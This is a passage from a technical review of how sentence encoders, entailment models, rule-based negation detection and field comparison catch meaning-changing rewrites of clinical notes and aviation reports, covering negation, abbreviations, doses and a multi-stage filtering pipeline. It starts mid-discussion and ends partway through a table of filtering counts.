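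To test more than one sentence, Cao repeated the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs rated for similarity, using a tool that adds or removes a verbal negation. Among pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation in 77.25% of cases on average. In the other 23% or so, no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negation. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. The encoders thus score a negated sentence much like one in which "some important information differs", which is roughly where the rating scale would put it. That may be acceptable for a search engine, but a meaning-preservation filter has to reject the negated sentence.

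The size of this problem depends on how much the valid rewrites change. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a language model wrote sentences based on 1,200 words and then varied them. The researchers measured the average angle between the vectors of the original and varied sentences. The table shows three of the seven models they tested.

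| Change to the sentence | Sentence-BERT | SimCSE | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 9.4° | 11.2° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 21.0° | 14.9° |
| A negation added | 38.5° | 26.8° | 19.7° |
| The whole sentence paraphrased | 42.6° | 26.2° | 25.9° |

In all seven models, a negation moved the vector further on average than a synonym did. In six of the seven, a paraphrase moved it further than the negation did. A cosine threshold may therefore give some protection when the only valid edits are single synonyms, as in TextFooler's search, but much less when a language model rewrites whole sentences. The averages don't show how often individual cases overlap.

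Li and colleagues changed the meaning of sentences by editing a graph of each one, and compared negation with other kinds of change. They gave 29 encoders an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an altered version. An encoder failed if it scored the altered version at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Change in the altered version | Share of cases in which encoders failed |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 30.96% |
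| A negation added | 29.17% |
| Two participants swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.84% |
| A detail deleted | 10.33% |
| A word replaced by a broader term | 8.69% |

The encoders were about three times as likely to miss a reversal as a lost detail. One likely reason is that deleting a word or choosing a broader one changes the content words, which strongly affect the vector, while a negation leaves them unchanged. The comparison is somewhat uneven because an entailment model had already removed altered sentences that did not clearly contradict the original, so the remaining deletions and broader terms were unusually drastic.

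Li and colleagues also found that encoders did much worse when the true paraphrase used different words. The encoder LaBSE scored 0.97 out of 1 across all five kinds of change on a dataset whose paraphrases closely matched the original wording, but 0.54 on one whose paraphrases shared far fewer words with the originals. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Rewrites A and B of the running note are an example of the harder test.

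A negation lowers the similarity score even less in a long sentence. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used the encoder SONAR to compare versions of a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations stating that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98. The negated version may have scored higher because it adds only one word to the original, while the harmless edit adds two.

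The example is less clear-cut than Kersting and colleagues suggest, because "not" falls within the scope of "may". Funding that may be available may also not be available, so both sentences can be true at once. The edit changes what the reader should expect but does not flatly contradict the original. A clearer test would have paired "will be available" with "will not be available".

Kersting and colleagues also counted errors in both directions, which is rarer. They took pairs of sentences from the regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either changing the wording slightly or contradicting or distorting the meaning. A baseline method then compared each rewritten pair by cosine similarity with the closest pair in the regulations, leaving about half the cases undecided. In the rest, it wrongly flagged 6 of 10,606 faithful rewrites and missed 1,185 (25%) of the 4,751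 that contradicted or distorted the original. Kersting and colleagues acknowledge that some of the contradictions may have been easy to spot. The unchanged first sentence probably made the altered pairs look more like the originals, as an unchanged paragraph would in an altered clinical note.

### Whether entailment models solve the problem

In Chen and Eger's tests, entailment models were better than other measures at catching content errors, including added negations. The failures of the 29 encoders are not further evidence for entailment models, because those test items were selected using an entailment model.

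Older tests were less encouraging. In 2020, Hossain and colleagues took 500 sentence pairs from each of three inference datasets and added negations to the main verbs, making three new pairs from each original. Negation interacts with entailment in ways that a simple rule cannot capture, so people had to label the new pairs by hand. A constructed medical example shows why:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
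|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia | The patient has a lung infection | Entailment |
| The patient does not have pneumonia | The patient has a lung infection | Neutral |
| The patient has pneumonia | The patient does not have a lung infection | Contradiction |
| The patient does not have pneumonia | The patient does not have a lung infection | Neutral |

According to Cao's summary of this work, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still had difficulty with negation after extra training on negated pairs. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and later entailment models such as DeBERTa may do better.

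In the last row, as with chest pain at rest, negation reverses the direction of entailment, so only the hypothesis entails the premise. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark of reasoning with negation, describes earlier experiments in which BERT failed on this pattern after training on SNLI and MultiNLI but succeeded after further training on suitable examples. This suggests that the failure came from the training data rather than a limit of the model.

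Such a failure may not harm a filter that requires entailment in both directions. A model that ignores "no" would compare "no pneumonia" with "no lung infection" as if both were positive statements. It would wrongly predict that the first entails the second and that the second does not entail the first. Because one direction still fails, the filter would correctly reject the rewrite. The failure is dangerous when a negation cue appears in only one of the texts. The same model would predict that "no pneumonia" and "pneumonia" entail each other, and the filter would accept a complete reversal of meaning. An accuracy figure that mixes both kinds of pair is therefore a poor guide to a filter's false accepts. A tester would need to count how many pairs the filter accepts when they differ only in whether a finding is present.

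Double negation can also cause false rejects, because a faithful rewrite may add one negation and cancel it with another. "The valve is open" and "The valve is not closed" mean the same if the valve has only two positions. Cao tested encoders on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which the encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences containing negations and antonyms. Random guessing would score 33% on average. The older encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, eight newer ones averaged 59%, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, reached 82%. The studies described here give no comparable figure for entailment models.

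Uncertainty is a separate difficulty because a finding can be possible as well as present or absent. "Cannot exclude fracture" contains two negatives and means that a fracture is possible. Rewriting it as "fracture" overstates the finding, while "no fracture" rules out a possibility the radiologist left open. An entailment model can label such pairs neutral, but a filter that checks only for contradiction would let many of them through, including the change from "may be available" to "may not be available".

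Clinical evidence is more limited, and some of it suggests that medical training does not teach a model to interpret the word "no" correctly. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 235 questions asking which finding was present on a chest X-ray. The options included the correct finding, the same finding with "No" in front of it, and another finding. MedGemma-4B, a model specialised for medicine, chose the negated option 153 times, and the general-purpose GPT-4o did so 25 times. Asking models to reason step by step reduced some of these errors but made others worse.

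Choosing an answer about an image is a different task from comparing two notes, so these counts are not error rates for a filter. None of the studies in this section tested an entailment model on pairs of clinical notes that differ only in a negation.

### Retraining an encoder on negated pairs

A direct repair is to train the encoder to move sentences and their negations apart. Truong and colleagues started from all-mpnet-base-v2 and had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each sentence. A hedged version weakens the claim with words such as "probably" or "it is unclear if". They discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original, leaving 31,000 sentences and 248,000 training triples.

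Each triple has an original, a hedged version that should stay close and a negated version that should move away. If $s^+$ is the cosine between the original and the hedged version, and each $s^-$ is the cosine between the original and a negated version, the training loss for one original is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum e^{s^-}}.$$

With one negated version and equal cosines, the loss is 0.69. If the negated version's cosine drops by 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51. The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so training doesn't determine what a given score means. A tester who switches to the new encoder therefore has to set the threshold again.

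| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: ranking documents for queries that differ in negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| M3-Counterfactual: altered biomedical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |

Random guessing would score 25 on NevIR, so the original encoder did far worse than chance. A model that ignored negation would also score far below chance, because it would rank the same document first for both queries and always get one of them wrong.

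Truong and colleagues describe the losses on general tasks as a trade-off that grows with more training. The losses in retrieval and clustering matter little if the tester keeps a separate encoder for filtering, because a filter does neither task. The three-point drop in general similarity matters more, but it is still small compared with the gains.

The treatment of hedging is a bigger concern for clinical use. The training rewards the encoder for placing "I will probably go to school" near "I will go to school". If this carries over to clinical notes, "probable pneumonia" will move closer to "pneumonia", although the first is a suspicion and the second a diagnosis. The biomedical test rewards the same behaviour, giving the highest target score to a hedged statement, a middle score to one beginning "There is no evidence that", and the lowest to a negated one. The middle score would be wrong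 for a radiologist's "no evidence of fracture", which normally means that the fracture is absent. A developer could use the same method with hedged versions as negative examples, but Truong and colleagues did not test this.

### Re-weighting the vector

Cao's repair requires less computation because it leaves the encoder unchanged and only reweights the dimensions of its vectors. It assumes that the vectors already contain information about negation but that topic outweighs it, as in the three-dimensional example.

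The method starts from training triplets of a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negation $N$. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension. For dimension $k$, the method calculates how much that term favours the paraphrase:

$$v_k = \frac{T_k P_k}{|T|\,|P|} - \frac{T_k N_k}{|T|\,|N|}.$$

It averages $v_k$ over all the triplets, rescales the averages so that the largest is 1, and gives each dimension a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar{v}_k}$. A larger $a$ gives more weight to the dimensions that detect negation. In the example, multiplying the third dimension by 4 gives $T = (10, 0, 4)$, $P = (10, 3, 4)$ and $N = (10, 0, -4)$. The paraphrase's cosine rises only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.963, while the negation's falls from 0.980 to 0.724.

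Real encoders do not isolate negation in a single dimension, and the gains are smaller. On simple negations, the average accuracy of the eight newer encoders rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation of their scores with human ratings fell by about one point. The best encoder reached 89.3%, which means it still placed the negation closer than the paraphrase about one time in nine.

The weights also depend on the examples used to find them. Weights found with simple negations raised the newer encoders' average on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, whereas weights found with 200 examples from that benchmark raised it by 14.5 points, to 73.7%. A tester working with clinical notes would probably need clinical triplets containing phrases such as "denies", "negative for" and "rule out". A few hundred may be enough for most of the benefit, since going from 500 to 1,000 examples made no significant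 difference.

### Comparing findings explicitly

Software can also extract what each text asserts and compare the results, without relying on a single score. NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, is a well-known rule-based method for doing this in clinical text. It works roughly as follows:

1. A dictionary locates findings and diseases, such as "SOB" or "MI".
2. A list of phrases locates negation cues, such as "denies", "no" and "negative for".
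3. A separate list identifies phrases that only look like negations, such as "no increase" or "Gram-negative", and ignores them.
4. Each cue negates the findings within its scope, which extends over a fixed number of words or until a word such as "but" ends it.

ConText, a later extension, also records whether a finding is recent, historical or hypothetical, and whether it concerns the patient or someone else, such as a parent. A filter can store each finding as a tuple $(f, s, t, e)$, where $f$ is the finding, $s$ is its status (present, absent or possible), $t$ is the time and $e$ is the person. If $A(x)$ is the set of tuples for text $x$, the filter accepts a rewrite $x'$ only when

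$$A(x) = A(x').$$

In the running note, "denies" covers "SOB" and stops at the end of the sentence. "No" covers "hx of MI", and "hx" marks the heart attack as historical. No cue covers "CP", so the chest pain is present. Applying the same rules to rewrites B and C gives:

| Finding | Original | Rewrite B | Rewrite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Present, recent | Present, recent | Present, recent |
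| Shortness of breath | Absent, recent | Present, recent | Absent, recent |
| Heart attack | Absent, historical | Absent, historical | Present, historical |

The filter rejects both rewrites because one entry in each has changed. It also identifies the changed entry, which cosine similarity cannot do. The other words in the note don't affect the result, so adding three paragraphs of unchanged history would not hide the reversal.

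Fang and colleagues used an explicit rule to correct negation errors in a controlled setting. When a question asks which finding is present and the model chooses "No X", their software replaces that answer with "X" if the match is unambiguous. This raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6%. The repair is unusually safe in this format because there is exactly one negated option and "No X" can never be the right answer to such a question, neither of which is guaranteed in a free-text note.

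Errors in scope are the main weakness of the rules. They cancel out if the software misreads a phrase the same way in both texts, because the two sets still match. But they can make the filter reject a faithful rewrite that changes the construction. Suppose a scope covers five words, and the original reads "No fever, chills, night sweats, weight loss, cough or rash". The scope ends before "cough", so the software records a cough and a rash as present. If the rewrite gives each symptom its own "no", the software correctly records both as absent, and the filter rejects the rewrite because the sets differ.

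Extending the scope of the negation to the end of the sentence fixes that list but causes errors elsewhere. "No fever, cough for three days" probably means the patient does have a cough, but the longer scope would negate it. A person can infer this from the duration, but software needs a rule to do so.

The comparison also depends on the dictionary and the phrase lists. If the dictionary lacks a finding, the filter cannot detect when it changes from absent to present. Uncertainty is especially hard to capture in a list because some sentences convey it without the usual words. Truong and colleagues cite an example from scientific writing, where saying that further research is needed to establish a causal link expresses uncertainty without a hedging word. Similarly, "awaiting troponin", which refers to a blood test for heart damage, leaves a diagnosis open.

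## Abbreviations, doses and other domain notation

Software that compares findings must recognise "SOB" and "MI" before it can decide whether either is present. Abbreviations can cause a filter to make two opposite errors. It may reject the correct expansions in rewrite A of the running note, and it may accept rewrite D, which wrongly expands "MI" to "mitral insufficiency". Changing the similarity threshold is unlikely to fix both errors. Rewrite D shares far more wording with the original than rewrite A does, so a threshold loose enough to accept A will probably accept D too.

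### How a short form loses its meaning

A transformer's vocabulary contains common words and word fragments, and its tokeniser splits rarer strings into pieces. It might split "AVSS", which clinicians write for "afebrile, vital signs stable", into "av" and "ss", neither of which relates to fever. The model can learn what the combination means, but only from texts that make the meaning clear. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* points out a similar problem with search engines, where a search for "thrombosis" misses a note that contains only "DVT" (deep vein thrombosis).

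Preprocessing can remove further clues. The Universal Sentence Encoder lowercases its input, which turns the abbreviation "US" (ultrasound) into the pronoun "us". In *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (2022), Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues found 180 medical abbreviations that are also English words. Keeping the capitals helps only partly, because clinicians often type abbreviations in lower case.

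Removing punctuation is riskier. *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) lowercases each abbreviation and deletes its full stops, so that "O.C." and "oc" share an entry. This is sensible for looking up abbreviations, but deleting full stops throughout a note would turn "1.0 mg" into "10 mg".

Many abbreviations also have several senses. Grossman Liu and colleagues merged eight inventories into one with 104,057 abbreviations, of which 23% have more than one sense. "PA" has 142, including physician assistant, psoriatic arthritis and Pennsylvania. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026), an article on acronyms in medical records, lists chest pain, cerebral palsy, cleft palate and cardiopulmonary among the senses of "CP". Harshe and colleagues cite a case in which someone misread "CP", meaning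 cleft palate, as cerebral palsy, and clinicians believed for four years that the patient had cerebral palsy.

Sometimes the rest of the sentence shows what an abbreviation means. In Rajkomar and colleagues' example "45 yo m pt undergoing pt for lbp", a reader who knows that "lbp" is low back pain can tell that the first "pt" is the patient and the second is physical therapy. Other abbreviations require information from outside the text. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" means Alcoholics Anonymous on one Florida hospital's approved list and acute appendectomy on a list from Idaho. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, expects each hospital to standardise its abbreviations but does not require a list of approved ones. A filter that receives only two sentences cannot determine which hospital's usage applies.

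Knowing which department a note comes from can help identify what an abbreviation means. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes a system that helps experts assign standard codes to clinical text and expands "PCI" as percutaneous coronary intervention when the note comes from cardiology. But the department would not show which meaning of "MI" is intended in the running note, because a heart attack and a leaking heart valve are both cardiology diagnoses.

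### What language models know about clinical shorthand

Researchers usually use the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI) to test whether a model can choose the right sense of an abbreviation. *Training without training data* (2019) describes it as a set of notes from hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota, with about 500 hand-labelled samples per abbreviation. *MeDAL* (2020) introduced a much larger training dataset, made by replacing long forms in medical abstracts with abbreviations. *Token Classification for Disambiguating Medical Abbreviations* (2022) reports that MeDAL has 14 million abstracts and 4,866 abbreviations, with an average of 3.35 senses per abbreviation in the sample that paper used. Abstracts are written in full sentences, so they give more context than a terse note.

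Rajkomar and colleagues used public web pages instead of patient data. They replaced medical phrases in the pages with abbreviations from a dictionary and trained a language model with 80 billion parameters to restore the original text. The model found and correctly expanded 92.1% of the labelled abbreviations in CASI and 97.0% of those in snippets that clinicians wrote for the study.

On 30 of those snippets, the model scored 97.6% and three physicians averaged 88.7%. The gap overstates the difference in understanding, because the physicians could not look anything up and left some familiar abbreviations, such as "cm", unexpanded. When they tried to expand an abbreviation, they were right 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the model.

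A small error rate per abbreviation adds up over a note. The running note has six abbreviations ("Pt", "c/o", "CP", "SOB", "hx" and "MI"). If errors were independent, a system that handled 97% of abbreviations correctly would get all six right in about 83% of such notes, and a system that handled 92.1% correctly would get all six right in about 61%. In practice, errors cluster in ambiguous abbreviations. In CASI, Rajkomar and colleagues' model correctly expanded 99.9% of the unambiguous abbreviations it attempted and 94.9% of the ambiguous ones.

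General-purpose language models can now do this task without special training. *ACE-ICD* (2025), a paper on automated medical coding, cites three studies from 2024 in which prompted models did about as well on CASI as models trained for it.

A high score on CASI can still be misleading. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, point out that some snippets reveal the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" before an "EC fistula". A model can also do well by always choosing an abbreviation's most common sense. A filter that did this would reject every faithful expansion to a rarer sense and accept every wrong expansion to the common one.

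Jia and colleagues therefore rebalanced CASI and built a second test, MedLingo, which has 100 jargon terms from hospital discharge notes, each with very little context. The table shows the percentage of correct expansions for some of the models they tested.

| Model | CASI, rebalanced | MedLingo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 44 | 54 |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 71 |
| LLaMA 3.3 Instruct 70B | 76 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 96 |

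All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Models expanded an abbreviation correctly more often when more web documents linked it to its meaning, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72 on CASI. But an abbreviation's frequency on the web is only weakly related to its frequency in hospitals, with a correlation of 0.15 on MedLingo. "AVSS" appears 10,766 times in the discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimate that only 12 documents in the web corpus Dolma explain it, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. A filter can therefore fail on shorthand that clinicians use every day.

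Further training on medical text had mixed effects. MeLLaMA 13B, which was trained partly on hospital notes, scored 84% on MedLingo, compared with 61% for its base model. Those notes and MedLingo's jargon come from the same family of hospital records, which probably helped. OpenBioLLM 70B, another medical model, scored 80%, slightly below its base model's 83%.

Wrong expansions are also easy for people to miss. The sample question that Jia and colleagues print expands a high "creat" as "creatine", though it usually means creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. This may be only a typing error, but a filter has to catch plausible errors like it.

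### Abbreviations in similarity and entailment tests

Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, tested models on the two tasks that filters rely on, clinical entailment (using MedNLI) and rating the similarity of clinical sentences. They made at most one replacement per sample, either abbreviating a phrase or spelling out an abbreviation. In the table, the entailment scores are accuracies, and the similarity scores are correlations with expert ratings, multiplied by 100.

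| Task and model | Original text | Phrase abbreviated | Abbreviation spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, ClinicalBERT | 82.35 | 75.19 | 77.62 |
| Entailment, ClinicalXLNet | 85.12 | 77.56 | 79.02 |
| Similarity, ClinicalBERT | 83.71 | 73.85 | 77.57 |
| Similarity, ClinicalXLNet | 85.88 | 75.42 | 78.17 |

Both models were trained on hospital notes, yet both did worse after either change. For one pair of sentences about patients who denied breathing problems, ClinicalBERT correctly estimated the reference similarity of 4.5 out of 5. Its estimate fell to 3 when "SOB" and "CP" replaced the full phrases.

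Some of the decline may be legitimate, because some replacements may have used the wrong sense of an abbreviation and changed the correct answer. Moradi and colleagues took their expansions from general lists of abbreviations and did not check these samples individually. Ten people with medical training reviewed 30 samples covering twelve kinds of edit, including misspellings. By majority vote, 87% of the samples kept their meaning, 3% did not, and the rest were ties. Thirty samples are too few to estimate how often the abbreviation edits went wrong.

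These scores also don't measure a filter's error rate, because the models judged existing sentence pairs instead of comparing a text with its own rewrite. None of the studies described here directly measured how often a filter accepts a wrong expansion of an abbreviation or rejects a correct one. This is a gap in robustness testing, because Alkaeed and colleagues include abbreviation habits among the wording changes that affect medical language models.

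A tester could measure the filter's false-reject and false-accept rates with CASI. Jia and colleagues' version has 5,887 samples, each labelled with the intended sense. The tester would make two rewrites of each sample, one with the correct expansion and one with another listed sense of the same abbreviation. The false-reject rate would be the share of correct expansions the filter rejects, and the false-accept rate would be the share of wrong ones it accepts. The tester would have to remove samples that spell out the abbreviation elsewhere, because they make the test too easy.

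### Notation that has led to medication errors

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) publishes a list of error-prone abbreviations, symbols and ways of writing doses. Every entry comes from reports of medication errors that harmed or could have harmed patients. The Joint Commission has a shorter *Official “Do Not Use” List*. The table combines examples from both, and its last column gives the consequence of each misreading.

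| Notation | Intended meaning | Possible misreading | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | Morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate | The other drug | An opioid in place of a mineral salt, or the reverse |
| 4U | 4 units | 40 | Ten times the dose |
| Q.D. | Once a day | QID, four times a day | Four times the daily dose |
| QOD | Every other day | QID, four times a day | Eight times the daily dose |
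| 1.0 mg | 1 mg | 10 mg | Ten times the dose |
| .5 mg | 0.5 mg | 5 mg | Ten times the dose |
| AD | Right ear | OD, right eye | Treatment of the wrong organ |

Harshe and colleagues cite 29,974 errors attributed to abbreviations, 4.7% of the errors reported to a national American programme between 2004 and 2006. Reporting is voluntary, so the count does not measure how often people misread abbreviations.

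Many of these errors happen when people misread what is written. ISMP marks the entries that are mostly a problem in handwriting, and software reading typed text will not mistake a "U" for a zero. The lists are still useful to a tester because they identify tiny differences in text that can change a treatment. Some abbreviations, such as "MS", are ambiguous even when typed, and software can also make mistakes that people would not. Harshe and colleagues cite an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from recorded consultations, that expanded "BBL" as "Brazilian Butt Lift" when the abbreviation referred to a light treatment for facial skin.

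Whether an edit is safe can depend on the kind of document. Changing "1.0 mg" to "1 mg" in a drug order follows the Joint Commission's advice, so a filter should accept it. But the Joint Commission's *“Do Not Use” List* (2018) allows the final zero in a laboratory result, because it may show how precise the measurement is.

Official advice also changes. ISMP's 2021 list recommended "nanog" for nanogram and "NAS" for a drug given through the nose. The April 2024 revision advises against both, according to *ISMP updates list of error-prone medical abbreviations* in Becker's Hospital Review. A filter with built-in notation rules therefore needs updating, and testers should record which edition it follows.

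### Numbers, units, sides, times and drug names

Changing a number may barely change a sentence vector. Under the simplified assumptions used for the earlier table of text lengths, replacing "5" with "50" in a 20-token drug order gives a cosine similarity of about 0.995 between the original and altered orders. The altered order passes even a threshold of 0.98, although the dose is ten times too high.

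Entailment models should do better, since they caught most content errors in Chen and Eger's tests. But Chen and Eger used general text and combined wrong numbers with other errors in their accuracy figures, so their results don't give an error rate for doses.

Changing a unit can be just as serious. "500 mcg" and "500 mg" differ by one letter, but the second dose is 1,000 times larger. "0.5 g" and "500 mg" look different but are the same dose. A filter that relies on wording may accept the first change and reject the second.

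Even a simulated typing error can change a unit. Moradi and colleagues' deletion method removes a random letter, but never the first or last, from a word of at least three letters. If applied to "mcg", it always produces "mg". They do not report that this happened, but they treated such deletions as unlikely to change the meaning and did not screen the results. A safer method would leave doses and units unchanged.

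Sides of the body cause similar trouble because "left" and "right" appear in the same contexts. Eye and ear notation can mark the side with a single letter, as in "OD" for the right eye, "OS" for the left and "OU" for both. Changing a unit of time can also alter the meaning, since "MI 2 wks ago" and "MI 2 yrs ago" describe patients at very different stages of recovery. Moradi and colleagues also switched verbs between past and present, treating the edit as harmless. The switch makes little difference when the task is to find disease names, but "had chest pain" and "has chest pain" may call for different treatment.

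Drug names raise the opposite problem, because two unrelated words can refer to the same medicine. Jia and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gallifant and colleagues showing that language models are sensitive to whether a text uses a drug's brand or generic name. That finding concerns the models under test, but a filter built on a similar model could have the same weakness and reject a faithful rewrite that replaces "Tylenol" with "acetaminophen".

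Replacing a brand name can change the meaning of a text, because some brand names also specify a strength. In the names of the antibiotic Bactrim, for example, "SS" means single strength and "DS" means double strength. A rewrite that drops those letters loses the dose, and one that swaps them doubles or halves it. Names with similar spellings can also refer to different drugs, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

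### The same problems in aviation

Aviation text has its own ambiguous abbreviations. "CB" means a circuit breaker to a mechanic and a cumulonimbus (thundercloud) to a pilot. Lowercasing "U/S" (unserviceable) and removing the slash produces "us", which is also the lowercased abbreviation for ultrasound. Numbers matter as much as they do in medicine. Flight levels give altitude in hundreds of feet, so changing "FL100" to "FL110" changes the stated altitude by 1,000 feet, the usual minimum vertical distance between two aircraft. Left and right matter too, since confusing one engine with the other is equivalent to operating on the wrong side of a patient.

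*NASP-T* (Al Machot and Al Machot, 2025) lists jargon and abbreviations among the reasons general language models struggle with aviation reports. It cites two models trained on such reports, SafeAeroBERT and Aviation-BERT, which did better than general models at some classification tasks. This is weak evidence that either would make a good filter, because a classifier can correctly label a report as engine trouble without identifying which engine failed.

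Ihshaish and colleagues note that staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System replace tail numbers, operators and equipment identifiers with placeholders. Testers therefore cannot use these public reports to check whether a filter detects a changed tail number. A maintenance department would have to test that on its own records.

Other records of the same repair can settle an ambiguous abbreviation, but a rewriting model might also copy later findings from them into an earlier report. In Ihshaish and colleagues' illustration, a customer reports that a cockpit display "blanks intermittently in flight", and a technician later traces the fault to the processor. A model given both records might add the processor fault to the customer's report. The new version would be true, but it would contain a fact that nobody knew when the customer wrote. It would also reveal the answer to a classifier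 that has to predict which part needs replacing.

### Comparing typed fields

A tester can extend the explicit comparison of findings, described under negation, to typed fields, which each hold one kind of detail, such as a drug, a dose or a side. The check could work like this:

1. Look up each abbreviation in a sense inventory, and use the surrounding text, the department and the hospital to rule out senses.
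2. Link the remaining terms to codes in a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" match.
3. Convert numbers and units to a common form.
4. Attach each dose, route, frequency and duration to its drug, and each side and time to its finding. Assertion rules like those of NegEx supply whether a finding is present.
5. Compare the two sets of records field by field.

Existing systems already do parts of this. The pipeline in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* expands abbreviations from dictionaries, then links terms to SNOMED CT, a standard set of clinical codes. It uses the result to diagnose heart failure, not to compare rewrites.

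A constructed order reads "Digoxin 125 mcg PO daily. Drops to L ear BID x7d." Digoxin is a heart drug, "PO" means by mouth and "BID" means twice a day. A faithful rewrite is "Digoxin 0.125 mg by mouth once a day. Drops to the left ear twice a day for a week." A faulty one is "Digoxin 125 mg PO daily. Drops to L eye BID x7d."

| Field | Original | Faithful rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
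| Digoxin: dose | 125 mcg | 125 mcg | 125,000 mcg |
| Digoxin: route and frequency | Oral, once a day | Oral, once a day | Oral, once a day |
| Drops: site | Left ear | Left ear | Left eye |
| Drops: frequency and duration | Twice a day, 7 days | Twice a day, 7 days | Twice a day, 7 days |

The faithful rewrite changes most of the words and no fields. The faulty one changes two short strings, and the check catches both.

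Ambiguous abbreviations need a third outcome besides acceptance and rejection. Let $S(a, k)$ be the set of senses of abbreviation $a$ that remain possible in context $k$, and let $s$ be the sense that the rewrite gives it. The check can then follow this rule:

- Accept the expansion if $S(a, k) = \{s\}$.
- Reject it if $s \notin S(a, k)$.
- Otherwise, refer the pair to a person.

In the running note, "MI" could still mean either heart condition, so rewrites A and D would both go to a reviewer. A check that accepted any listed expansion would pass both. No one needs to decide what an abbreviation means when both texts keep it in the same context, as with "MI" in rewrites B and C.

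Values also have to stay attached to the right items. "Metoprolol 25 mg, lisinopril 10 mg" and "metoprolol 10 mg, lisinopril 25 mg" contain the same drugs and doses, so comparing drugs and doses separately would miss the swap. The software should not reduce an order to a daily total, because 10 mg twice a day and 20 mg once a day have the same total but are different instructions.

Matching synonyms is another source of error. When Grossman Liu and colleagues built their inventory, they trained models to decide whether two long forms of an abbreviation mean the same thing. On difficult pairs, the model they chose was right about 81% of the time when it called two forms synonyms, and it found about 79% of the true synonyms. It performed much better across all pairs, most of which are easy. In a filter, a missed synonym would cause a false reject, and a wrong match could cause a false accept.

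Like the comparison of findings, this check misses any detail the software doesn't extract. If the software doesn't recognise "x7d" as a duration, it will miss a change to "x70d". One safeguard is to send the pair to a reviewer if any number, unit, side or drug name in either text has not been assigned to a field.

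## Combining filters, language-model judges and expert review

No automatic check described so far catches every change of meaning, so some testers run several in sequence and finish with a human reviewer. Alkaeed and colleagues prepared their reworded medical questions this way and published the counts at each stage, which let readers work out how much each check contributed.

### From 2,000 rewrites to 1,761

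They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions, and 100 from another dataset, DiagnosisQA. Each question has a stem, which describes the case, and a list of possible answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, rewrote each stem in ten ways:

- spelling out abbreviations, and introducing them
- putting clinical terms into everyday language, and the reverse
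- reordering the sentence, and turning active verbs passive
- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style, and changing the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions required the model to preserve every clinical fact and to leave the stem alone if it could not make a change safely. But the software made the model try again, up to three times, whenever a rewrite was identical to the original. These rules conflict, because the software retried even the stems that the model had left alone for safety.

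Three NLI models then applied the bidirectional rule to each stem and its rewrite, with an entailment threshold of 0.85. A rewrite passed if at least two of the three accepted it. Such voting can reduce both false accepts and false rejects. For example, if each model wrongly passes 10% of invalid rewrites and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones, and the models' errors are independent, voting lowers both error rates to 2.8%.

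| Rule | Invalid rewrites that pass | Valid rewrites that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three must accept | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If the models always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 10% in both columns. The real benefit lies somewhere in between. All three models were trained on MultiNLI, so they have probably learned some of the same shortcuts. Only one of them, a version of PubMedBERT, was also trained on the clinical pairs in MedNLI, and the two general models can outvote it.

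Two language models, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each remaining rewrite kept the exact clinical meaning, answering yes or no. A licensed clinician spent three weeks reviewing the same rewrites by the same criteria, without seeing the models' answers. The clinician then rechecked the rewrites the models had rejected and reinstated those that were equivalent.

| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
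|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes by the NLI models | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Rejections by the judges | 12 | 11 | 23 |
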